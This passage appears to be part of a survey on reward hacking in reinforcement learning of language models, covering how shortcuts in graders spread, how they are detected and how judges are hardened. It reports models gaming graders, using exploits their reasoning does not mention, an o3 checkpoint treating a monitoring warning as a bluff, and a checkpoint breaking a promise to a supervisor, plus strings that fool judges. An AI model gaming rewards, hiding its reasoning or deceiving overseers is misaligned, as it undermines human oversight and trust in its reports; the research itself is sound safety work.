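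These experiments used one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that earlier researchers had already described. Planting the patterns shows that their frequency matters, but not how a policy first comes to write them. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy for each set of problems, which is enough to measure how often a planted pattern appears but too few to measure one that appears once in 100,000 responses. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses, so such a pattern might appear once or not at all.

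EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has been testing whether importance sampling can estimate how often such rare behavior occurs. This technique makes a rare event artificially common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. If the estimated rate were far too low for the behavior to appear in a whole training run, a developer could treat the run as fairly safe. Estimating the rate is difficult partly because many different strings can amount to the same exploit.

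### Errors that work on every question

An opening phrase is useful to a policy partly because it does not depend on the question. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested how much this matters with a tiny model trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its false-positive rate stayed constant. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

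Before training, about 13% of the rewarded responses were wrong. Training with GRPO lowered that figure by about 10 percentage points when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but raised it by about 66 points when all 64 problems had the same one. The break-even point came when roughly a quarter of the problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

The number of problems that share a checker error matters because the same parameters produce the answers to all the problems. If the checker accepts the string "07" on one problem, the update makes "07" a little more likely on the others too, and a rejection makes it less likely on all of them. A string therefore becomes more likely if the checker accepts it on most problems and less likely if the checker accepts it on only a few. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error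 no longer mattered.

They also derived an approximate condition for a shared error to grow. The share of the model's tendency to write the error that falls on problems where the checker accepts it must exceed the checker's acceptance rate across all responses. This is close to the condition in Lyu and colleagues' work, where a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than an average response.

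Fixing an error that a checker makes on every problem can improve accuracy more than fixing the same number of errors that differ from problem to problem. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. Removing either kind eliminates the same number of errors, so an ordinary audit would rate the two repairs equally. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the problem-specific errors removed. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 points to 38.

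The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the direction of the effect sometimes changed. At high learning rates with the Adam optimizer, even errors confined to a single problem grew. Still, the result fits what happens with language models. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, buggy programs that passed the visible tests were common at first and programs that copied the expected outputs were much rarer, but copying eventually dominated. Copying works on any problem with visible tests, whereas a buggy program passes only where the tests miss the bug.

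### Adding a known bias to a judge

With a rubric-based judge, a surface feature usually adds to a graded score, much as "silver" did in Prime Intellect's runs. Wang and colleagues studied this case with CHERRL, an environment that gives an otherwise ordinary judge a bias toward a chosen feature. One judge scores the response against its rubric, and another adds 0.5 if the response contains that feature. Recording the two scores separately shows whether the policy's responses are improving or only gaining the bonus.

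They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on medical questions from HealthBench. On each, they ran four separate experiments, each giving a bonus for one feature: particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, or a rigid three-part layout. They dated the shortcut's onset to the step when the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses.

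| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited tone on VerInstruct or layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available, as expected with low exposure.

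The odds ratio is the odds of finding a feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps of training. For example, if self-praise appeared in 5% of successful responses and 9% of unsuccessful ones, the odds would be 0.053 and 0.099, and the ratio 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature appears more often in successful responses, so training on the ordinary score makes it more common even without the bonus. The idea is similar to Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage.

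Within each dataset, models took longer to learn features with lower ratios. But there were only three features per dataset and one main run for each, and the pattern weakens in the follow-up runs. Wang and colleagues repeated the VerInstruct layout and HealthBench word experiments with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They report that the relationship held, but their figures show the opposite for this pair. With the bonus at 1.0, the layout had the higher ratio, 0.95 against 0.87, but the model took until step 262 to learn it, compared with step 70 for the word. Unlike exposure, the ratio also doesn't account for how often a feature appears, so a common feature and a very rare one can have the same ratio.

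The layout also spread more slowly after the policy had found it. With the main bonus of 0.5, the rewarded wording on HealthBench, a "feel free" style closing, went from 20% to 60% of the top-scoring responses in 18 steps. The three-part layout on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Doubling the bonus barely changed how fast the layout spread.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the layout was harder to write than the other features. They asked the untrained model directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the requested words every time, the tone in 98.67% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the layout in only 66%. A model can add a stock phrase to almost any response, but it has to maintain a fixed layout from beginning to end, and a partly correct layout earns no bonus.

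A shortcut that a model learns late can still do the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. Policies that learned to use the rewarded words or tone scored 44.4 and 43.2, while the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, well below the untrained model. Self-praise also did the most harm on the instruction-following test. It had the lowest odds ratio in both datasets, so training rewarded the policy for something that had tended to appear in worse responses.

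### The type of error and the error rate

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than how often they occur. They contrast the "python" experiment, in which a rare error caused a policy to lose its ability to do arithmetic, with work by Zhang on incomplete unit tests. Those tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tests stayed the same. Even after 800 steps, the policy had not learned to produce more of the wrong programs that the tests accepted.

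Errors that the policy can't trigger can still do harm. In a study by Zhu and Kang, wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. The error rate therefore affects how much accuracy falls, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a policy will collapse.

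According to Gupta and Joshi, the outcome also depends on what the starting model tends to write and how easily it can earn rewards without cheating. They cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

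Findings throughout this research may not apply to other model families, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results, including CHERRL's, come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

It isn't clear whether using Qwen models makes shortcuts look more or less likely than they are. Qwen models were the ones that cheated in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen3 models learned to exploit loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI tested them on about 750 programming problems it had built, with 26 kinds of loophole.

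EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

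## How shortcuts are detected

Researchers who plant a fault in a grader know which word or layout to count, but a developer running an ordinary training job has to spot a shortcut from whatever evidence is available. Training curves take almost no extra work to collect. Other methods require a trusted second grader, a way to rewrite the task, saved responses, readable reasoning or access to the model's weights.

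### Training curves

A sudden jump in score may indicate a shortcut, as in Su's run with the headings, and so may a sharp drop in response length, as in Zhao and colleagues' run with the bare opening phrases. Both can also occur without a shortcut, since scores often jump early in training when the policy learns the answer format, and responses can get shorter when it drops padding.

Plotting an oracle reward next to the training reward helps to tell these cases apart. The two curves can sit at different heights without any hacking, however. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, write a judge's score as a sum:

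judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

In this invented example, one judge adds 0.10 to every response's score, and another adds 0.50 only to the scores of responses that contain self-praise. The table shows both judges' average scores over a training run in which true quality barely changes.

| Step | True quality | Judge that adds 0.10 to everything | Share of responses with self-praise | Judge that adds 0.50 for self-praise |
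|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 20% | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 80% | 0.85 |

The first judge's curve stays 0.10 above true quality. Every response gets the same bonus, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean, and it doesn't affect which responses are reinforced. The second judge's bias depends on what the policy writes. Its average grows from 0.02 to 0.40 as self-praise becomes more common, so the judge's curve diverges from true quality. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as this pattern of average bias rising while true quality stays level or falls.

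The exact step at which the curves separate can be hard to identify. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds for the size of the gap and the frequency of the shortcut. The estimates ranged from step 91 to step 95 for the rewarded closing phrase on HealthBench, but from step 301 to step 443 for the three-part layout on VerInstruct.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the gap also depends on accuracy:

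training reward − oracle reward = FPR × share wrong − false-negative rate × share right

If a checker has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, its pass rate is 4 points above true accuracy when true accuracy is 20%, and 14 points below when true accuracy is 80%. With fixed error rates, the gap (pass rate minus true accuracy) always falls as the policy improves. If the gap rises while true accuracy holds steady or rises, at least one error rate must have changed. Either the checker is accepting more wrong answers, or the policy has learned to write its right answers in a form that the checker accepts. The second change is harmless, so a developer still has to read some responses to tell which one happened.

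The oracle only needs to grade a sample. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 questions at each checkpoint, which keeps the standard error of an accuracy estimate below 1.6 percentage points. With 100 questions, the error could be as high as 5 points, enough to hide the start of a shortcut.

### Changing the surface or the task

A second group of tests changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Su added headings to responses without changing their answers, and Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions without changing the mathematics. A similar test scores the same responses with a strict and a lenient answer extractor.

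In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) kept the model's response fixed and changed the task. Their puzzles describe eastbound and westbound trains, and the model must find a general rule that explains the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

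The usual checker tests only whether the proposed rule gives every train the right label. A model can therefore pass by writing "train0 is eastbound" and listing no others, without finding any rule. To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, left their colors and other attributes alone, and checked the model's original answer against the renamed puzzle. A correct rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called train0 anymore. They call the method isomorphic perturbation testing because the two puzzles are isomorphic, or identical in structure. It needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on closed models.

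Each model received 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed the original puzzle but failed the renamed version.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
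| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

With the usual checker alone, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hardest puzzles and GPT-5 about 50%, so the much weaker model would have looked better. Some of the shortcuts were also hard to recognize by eye. In one, GPT-5's answer looked like a general rule about the cars a train carries but only listed particular cars.

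Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts, because none of the other models they tested did. The comparison is weaker evidence than this suggests, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because the two OLMo-3 models took no shortcuts despite being trained with RLVR. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, took 13 shortcuts.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The first copy's reward came from the usual checker. Around step 250, its training reward kept climbing while its score on renamed puzzles leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's reward came from the renamed puzzles, and its two scores stayed close throughout. Renaming therefore provides an easily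 computed oracle reward for this kind of task.

The method depends on some part of the task that can change without affecting the right answer. Names in a logic puzzle are ideal, but a question about a real person's life has no equivalent. Renaming also detects only shortcuts that rely on the names. If all the eastbound trains happen to have short cars, a rule about short cars will pass both the original and renamed versions, even if it misses the intended pattern.

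### Reading the training logs

Saved responses often contain evidence of a shortcut, but someone has to know what to look for. OpenAI already suspected "goblin" and "gremlin" when it compared outputs with and without creature words. Wang and colleagues built an agent to search for shortcuts without a prior suspicion to guide it.

The agent, an LLM with analysis tools, gets the training step, prompt, response, overall score and rubric for each saved rollout. It doesn't get the separate bonus that would reveal the shortcut. It first compares responses from early and late in training, then forms a hypothesis about what changed, writes code to measure the change and narrows down when it began. In one run, it reported that the policy was repeating phrases containing "empower", the kind of word the biased judge had been rewarding.

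Wang and colleagues tested the agent on the six CHERRL runs in which the trained model had learned a shortcut. They compared it with the general coding tool Claude Code and with a simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. All three used Qwen3.5-plus. The table gives each one's estimate of the step at which the shortcut began.

| Run | Reference | Agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
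|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The agent dated the shortcut to within 16 steps on five of the six runs. Its largest error, 82 steps, came on the layout run, where the shortcut grew so gradually that the agent's date still fell within the reference range. The simple monitor missed all three medical runs, and it still missed three runs when Wang and colleagues also gave it the scores. A single medical answer that ends with a reassuring sentence looks normal, so a reader can only find the pattern by noticing that nearly every late response ends that way and the early ones didn't.

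Each run had one planted bias, but an ordinary judge may have several. All six runs contained a shortcut, so the results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

### Testing a checker before training

A developer can also look for faults in the grader before any policy trains against it. The ten-string audit did this for LLM judges. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) did it for rule-based checkers using fuzzing, a software engineering method in which testers feed a program many odd inputs to see what breaks.

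Ray's fuzzer takes a task with a known answer and generates responses with typical defects. Mathematical responses might contradict themselves or mention the right number before giving a wrong final answer. Calls to software tools might name the wrong tool, and programs might print the expected output without computing it. The checker under test and a stricter checker then grade each response. A response is a possible exploit if the first checker accepts it and the stricter one rejects it.

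For example, if the correct answer is 28, the fuzzer could produce "28 looks tempting, but the final answer is 20." A checker that takes the first number in the response accepts it, while one that reads the marked final answer rejects it.

Ray first tried the fuzzer on checkers with deliberate bugs. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Because Ray wrote both the bugs and the strict checkers, these results mainly show that the fuzzer works. Adding one check at a time was more informative because it showed which bug mattered most. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the wrong mathematical answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28.

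Bugs like these are easy to find by trial and error. With the faulty mathematics checker, a random search through Ray's response templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. A simple optimizer given only the rewards reached an average reward of 0.97, although just 15% of its responses were correct by the strict standard.

Ray also ran the fuzzer on existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 incorrect ones. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text without a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the prompt asked for. A stricter checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the ten.

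The stricter checker accepted 40 of the 100 responses instead of 50. The ten it dropped were exactly the ten that Ray counts as wrong, so it rejected no additional correct answers here. Ray presents the stricter checking as a trade-off because it accepted fewer responses. It might reject more correct answers in other formats, because the stricter checker failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses and Math-Verify only 10.

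A third tool, jsonschema, failed to parse any of the 80 faulty tool calls and rejected them all, so the test provided no evidence that it could recognize a faulty call. A false-positive rate is therefore of little use without the share of responses that the checker could parse.

Fuzzing can find only the kinds of fault its designer thought to generate. It also measures what the checker accepts, not what the policy tends to write, and a developer needs both measurements to estimate exposure as Lyu and colleagues use the term.

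### The model's stated reasoning

Searching a reasoning model's written steps can sometimes reveal a shortcut, but a model can also use a shortcut without mentioning it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that models trained in environments with exploitable hints used the hints far more often than they acknowledged them in their reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies a similar problem in code repair, which it calls silent reward hacking. A model receives a faulty program and the tests that will grade the repair. It can pass by submitting a table of the expected outputs, while its reasoning describes an ordinary search for the bug. The paper measures disclosure by counting the lookup-table solutions for which the model's reasoning also contains lookup code.

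Another approach tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* cuts the reasoning off after each token and measures how likely the model is to give its final answer from that point. If that answer is almost as likely after the first few tokens as after the full reasoning, the causal importance of the reasoning is close to zero.

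RLVR lowered this measure on 19 of 40 tasks for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Another measure, which tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17 tasks. Other researchers have used a measure similar to the first to detect reward hacking in mathematics and code. A low value is only a reason to investigate further. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy, so the model may not have needed the reasoning.

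Even explicit reasoning about a grader can be hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The prompt asks for an odd or an even number, but a stray block of data hints that the opposite choice will earn a higher reward. A checkpoint from late in capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that a person would read its reasoning, and in some of those cases it wrote that the warning might be a bluff.

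The late checkpoint also repeatedly went through nearly every plausible reading of the prompt, so a reader could find support in its text for almost any explanation of why the model gave its answer.

### Habit or reward-seeking

A policy may open a response with "Solution" because training made that word likely, or because it has inferred that its grader rewards the word. The responses look the same, but the second policy could change its behavior as soon as it learned that the grader had changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, presents a test to distinguish between the two kinds of policy.

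They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the documents for one copy, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and Højmark and colleagues calculate

grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

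If a model writes comprehensions out of habit, its two copies will use them about equally often and the gap will be near zero, even if the habit began because a grader once rewarded it. If the model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the two copies will write different code and the gap will be large.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the post that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests. Such a model games its reward, but it may do so without ever reasoning about how the grader works. The same is probably true of many template and keyword shortcuts.

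The documents give the grader and another party conflicting preferences because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. This assumption spoiled the results of early trials that included only one party's preference. Højmark and colleagues also left the preferences out of the prompt, because models often recognize such statements as signs of a test.

Researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the increase was uncertain on some tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, for example, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to stated preferences in general.

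The same method gave a more worrying result in a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
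| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. A fixed habit of finishing the task no matter what would have continued despite that belief.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the tests these models had learned to edit, so the training seems to have taught them more than how to edit those tests.

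The o3 results come from a single training run. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. The method also takes a lot of compute, since testing three coding habits and four parties required 36 fine-tuned models for every checkpoint.

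The study also shows why reading a model's stated reasoning is not enough to detect shortcuts. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of responses, but reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32%.

### Internal features

A shortcut that doesn't appear in a model's text might still be visible in its internal activity. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for signs of shortcuts there in small models trained with GRPO to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could label each one by whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and what strategic situation the player faced.

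They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reduced the result to a two-dimensional map of the positions. They then measured how clearly each property separated positions along the map's main axis. The values in the table come from a middle layer of the network, and higher values mean clearer separation.

| Property | Before training | After training |
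|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry between boards | 26 | 12 |

The stage of the game, which the model can read off the board in the prompt, became the dominant feature, while strategy and symmetry remained weak. The model chose matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only a little over half the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the models to make better use of what was already in the prompt and added no new strategic concepts. Format can't explain most of the improvement, because untrained models that had to use the same template chose the best move at most 8% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for trained ones.

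Further tests by Nagar and Tan show that such a map can mislead developers about what training added and which layers control the model's moves. Simple classifiers could already identify the turn and the stage of the game perfectly from the untrained model's activity, so training had made the stage more prominent without adding information about it. The middle layers, where the map changed most, did not seem to control the choice of move. When Nagar and Tan copied activity from one board to another at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

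Nagar and Tan's study is only indirectly about shortcuts, because the answer key was correct and the models had no faulty grader to exploit. They measured activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and tested only properties they had defined or found in their own clusters. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Researchers at Anthropic, whose work Højmark and colleagues summarize, looked inside models for signs that they were aware of a grader. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior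 and lowered its training reward, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But a model can be aware of a grader without exploiting it, and it may use a habitual opening phrase without any such awareness.

### What each method misses

| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and length curves | Nothing extra | Habits that change neither, such as an occasional goblin metaphor |
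| Gap from an oracle reward | A trusted grader | Policies that fool the oracle too, as Liu and colleagues' did |
| Rewriting the response or task | A change that leaves the right answer right | Shortcuts that don't depend on what changed |
| Comparing early and late logs | Saved responses | Shortcuts that were already common when training began |
| Fuzzing the checker | The checker and a stricter reference | Faults that nobody thought to try |
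| Stated reasoning | Readable reasoning | Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention |
| Changing beliefs about the grader | The ability to fine-tune the model | Fixed habits |
| Internal features | The model's weights | Features that nobody tested |

Several of these methods would have missed the empty think tags that Mule and colleagues found. Accuracy had held up, so neither an accuracy oracle nor a fuzzer that checked only for wrong answers would have detected the problem. Reading the outputs exposed it, as it did for Tang and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues.

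Once a shortcut has started to spread, a person can find it by reading relatively few responses. A random sample of 100 has an over 99% chance of including a shortcut that appears in 5% of responses, and a 63% chance of including one that appears in 1%. The reader still has to recognize the shortcut, which is much easier if it is a lone "{" than if it is a polite closing sentence.

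## Making the grader harder to fool

A developer who finds a shortcut can retrain the judge, change its prompt, combine it with another checker, or change how its verdicts become a reward. Researchers usually test these repairs on a fixed set of responses. Training a policy against the repaired judge is a harder test, because the optimizer will reinforce any remaining error.

### Retraining a judge on opening sentences

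Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 graded examples used to train Multi-sub RM, one of the safest judges in their ten-string audit. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find" and then repeats what the question asked for. They labeled all these sentences as wrong, checked that none matched the ten test strings, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the enlarged dataset to produce judges they call Master-RMs.

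The table gives false-positive rates on the ten strings, in percent. The first three judges share the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

| Judge | Average | Highest single rate | "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained to grade | 12.6 | 31.0 | 20.3 |
| Multi-sub RM, 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| Master-RM-7B, 180,000 examples | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
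| Master-RM-32B, 180,000 examples | 0.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Ordinary grading examples account for most of the improvement, and adding opening sentences as training examples removed most of the remaining errors. The added examples also reduced errors on symbols, even though they included none. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM, which was trained without the added examples, accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 11.5% of questions, compared with 0.1% for Master-RM-7B, which was trained with them.

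The repair takes few resources and did not make the judge noticeably stricter with real answers. Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM (kappa of 0.90 versus 0.91). It scored slightly lower on VerifyBench and slightly higher on a harder version of that benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against either Master-RM, so the near-zero rates apply only to ten fixed strings. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tried many more, using an automated search for short, natural-looking strings that change a judge's verdict from no to yes. At least one of their strings fooled the published Master-RM on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the test set, while the ten original strings almost never did. Master-RM never accepted a real but wrong solution when they added their strings to the end of it.

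### Training a policy against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues also used the strings they found to retrain judges. Each judge learned from 10,000 examples, half of them correct. The wrong half contained bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. The correct half contained reference answers with messy text in front of them, which should discourage a judge from rejecting answers just for being untidy. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added weights.

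They then used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, with and without this hardening, to provide the reward in GRPO. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained for 500 steps on 500 MATH problems and generated 8,000 responses per run. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

| Result on MATH, ten runs per judge | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
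| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Accepted responses that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy, by a rough answer match | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs that ended with very short responses | 5 | 2 |

Hardening the judge cut the mean number of false positives per run nearly sixteenfold, but a few very bad runs had raised the original judge's mean. Gupta and Joshi report that the median fell about fourfold, from 168 to 40. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge, and none did with the hardened one.

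Empty responses made up 88% of the original judge's false positives across the two datasets. The number of empty responses wrongly accepted fell from 11,594 to 74 with the hardened judge, even though the search had focused on other kinds of strings. Two of the MATH runs with the hardened judge still drifted towards responses of fewer than 30 words, so hardening the judge did not fully stabilize training.

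The benefit of hardening the judge is less clear for a stronger policy. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against the original judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three runs, all below the threshold for collapse. It could solve more of the problems, so it had less to gain from empty answers.

A judge that resists the strings found by search can still fail in training. General-Verifier accepted those strings on fewer than 4% of problems, but all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When the policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier generated the missing answer itself and accepted it.

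New strings can still fool hardened judges. Gupta and Joshi report that strings from a fresh search had false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31% against these judges. A search based on text the hardened judges were themselves likely to write found nothing that worked, so the successful strings came from searches using other models. The policy being trained is also a different model from its judge, so it may well write text that the judge would not.

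### Consulting a model only when the rule rejects

A combined verifier corrects a rule's false negatives by having an LLM judge recheck the responses the rule rejected. Huang and colleagues built one that added 2.3 points on mathematics for about a quarter more training time. It added 3.6 points on general science questions, where their rule recognized only 47% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a faster version called TinyV, whose 1.5-billion-parameter judge added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. TinyV's developers did not report how often their judge accepts wrong answers.

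That omission matters because the rule offers no protection against the judge's false positives:

combined FPR = rule's FPR + (1 − rule's FPR) × judge's FPR on what the rule rejects

Suppose the rule never accepts a lone "{" and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Every "{" goes to the judge, so the combined verifier also accepts it 60% of the time. The policy trained by Huang and colleagues exploited their fine-tuned judge in this way, but not the discriminative judge xVerify. Accepting a response only when both graders accept it would also block the symbol, but would bring back all the rule's false negatives.

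Another combination limits when the process reward model (PRM) can influence training. In a study by Agrawal that Gupta and Joshi summarize, using a PRM's score as the whole reward cut a policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%. Using the PRM only for groups in which every rollout failed the ordinary check avoided this drop. Those groups would otherwise have provided no training signal, and in all other groups the reward still depended on whether the answer was correct.

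### Leaving the question out of the prompt

In Zhao and colleagues' audit, deleting the question from the judge's prompt nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-72B's false positives on mathematics and cut the average rate on their other mixed-subject set from 51.4% to 4.9%. It also makes each call slightly cheaper. Qwen2.5-7B improved less evenly. Its average false-positive rate on MATH fell from 22.1% to 6.1%, but it still accepted the word "Solution" as an answer to 22.2% of the problems.

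Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question only for mathematics, since a judge sometimes needs it to tell whether two answers match. If the key is "3" and the response is "180 minutes", the response is right only if the question asked for hours. Their comparison measured only false positives, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the shorter prompt would reject. Lyu and colleagues found much higher rates without the question, which is a good reason to test the exact prompt and judge before relying on this change.

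Removing detailed grading rules from the prompt may also help, as it seemed to in Su's later runs. Adding instructions is less promising, since Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted colons as solutions even when instructed to reject unclear ones.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

A judge without a reference answer has to decide for itself whether a response is right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on such a judge's verdicts. Gemma-3-12B wrote several answers to each grade-school problem and judged them itself. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model never saw the answer key while answering or judging, and Zhou used the key only to measure accuracy.

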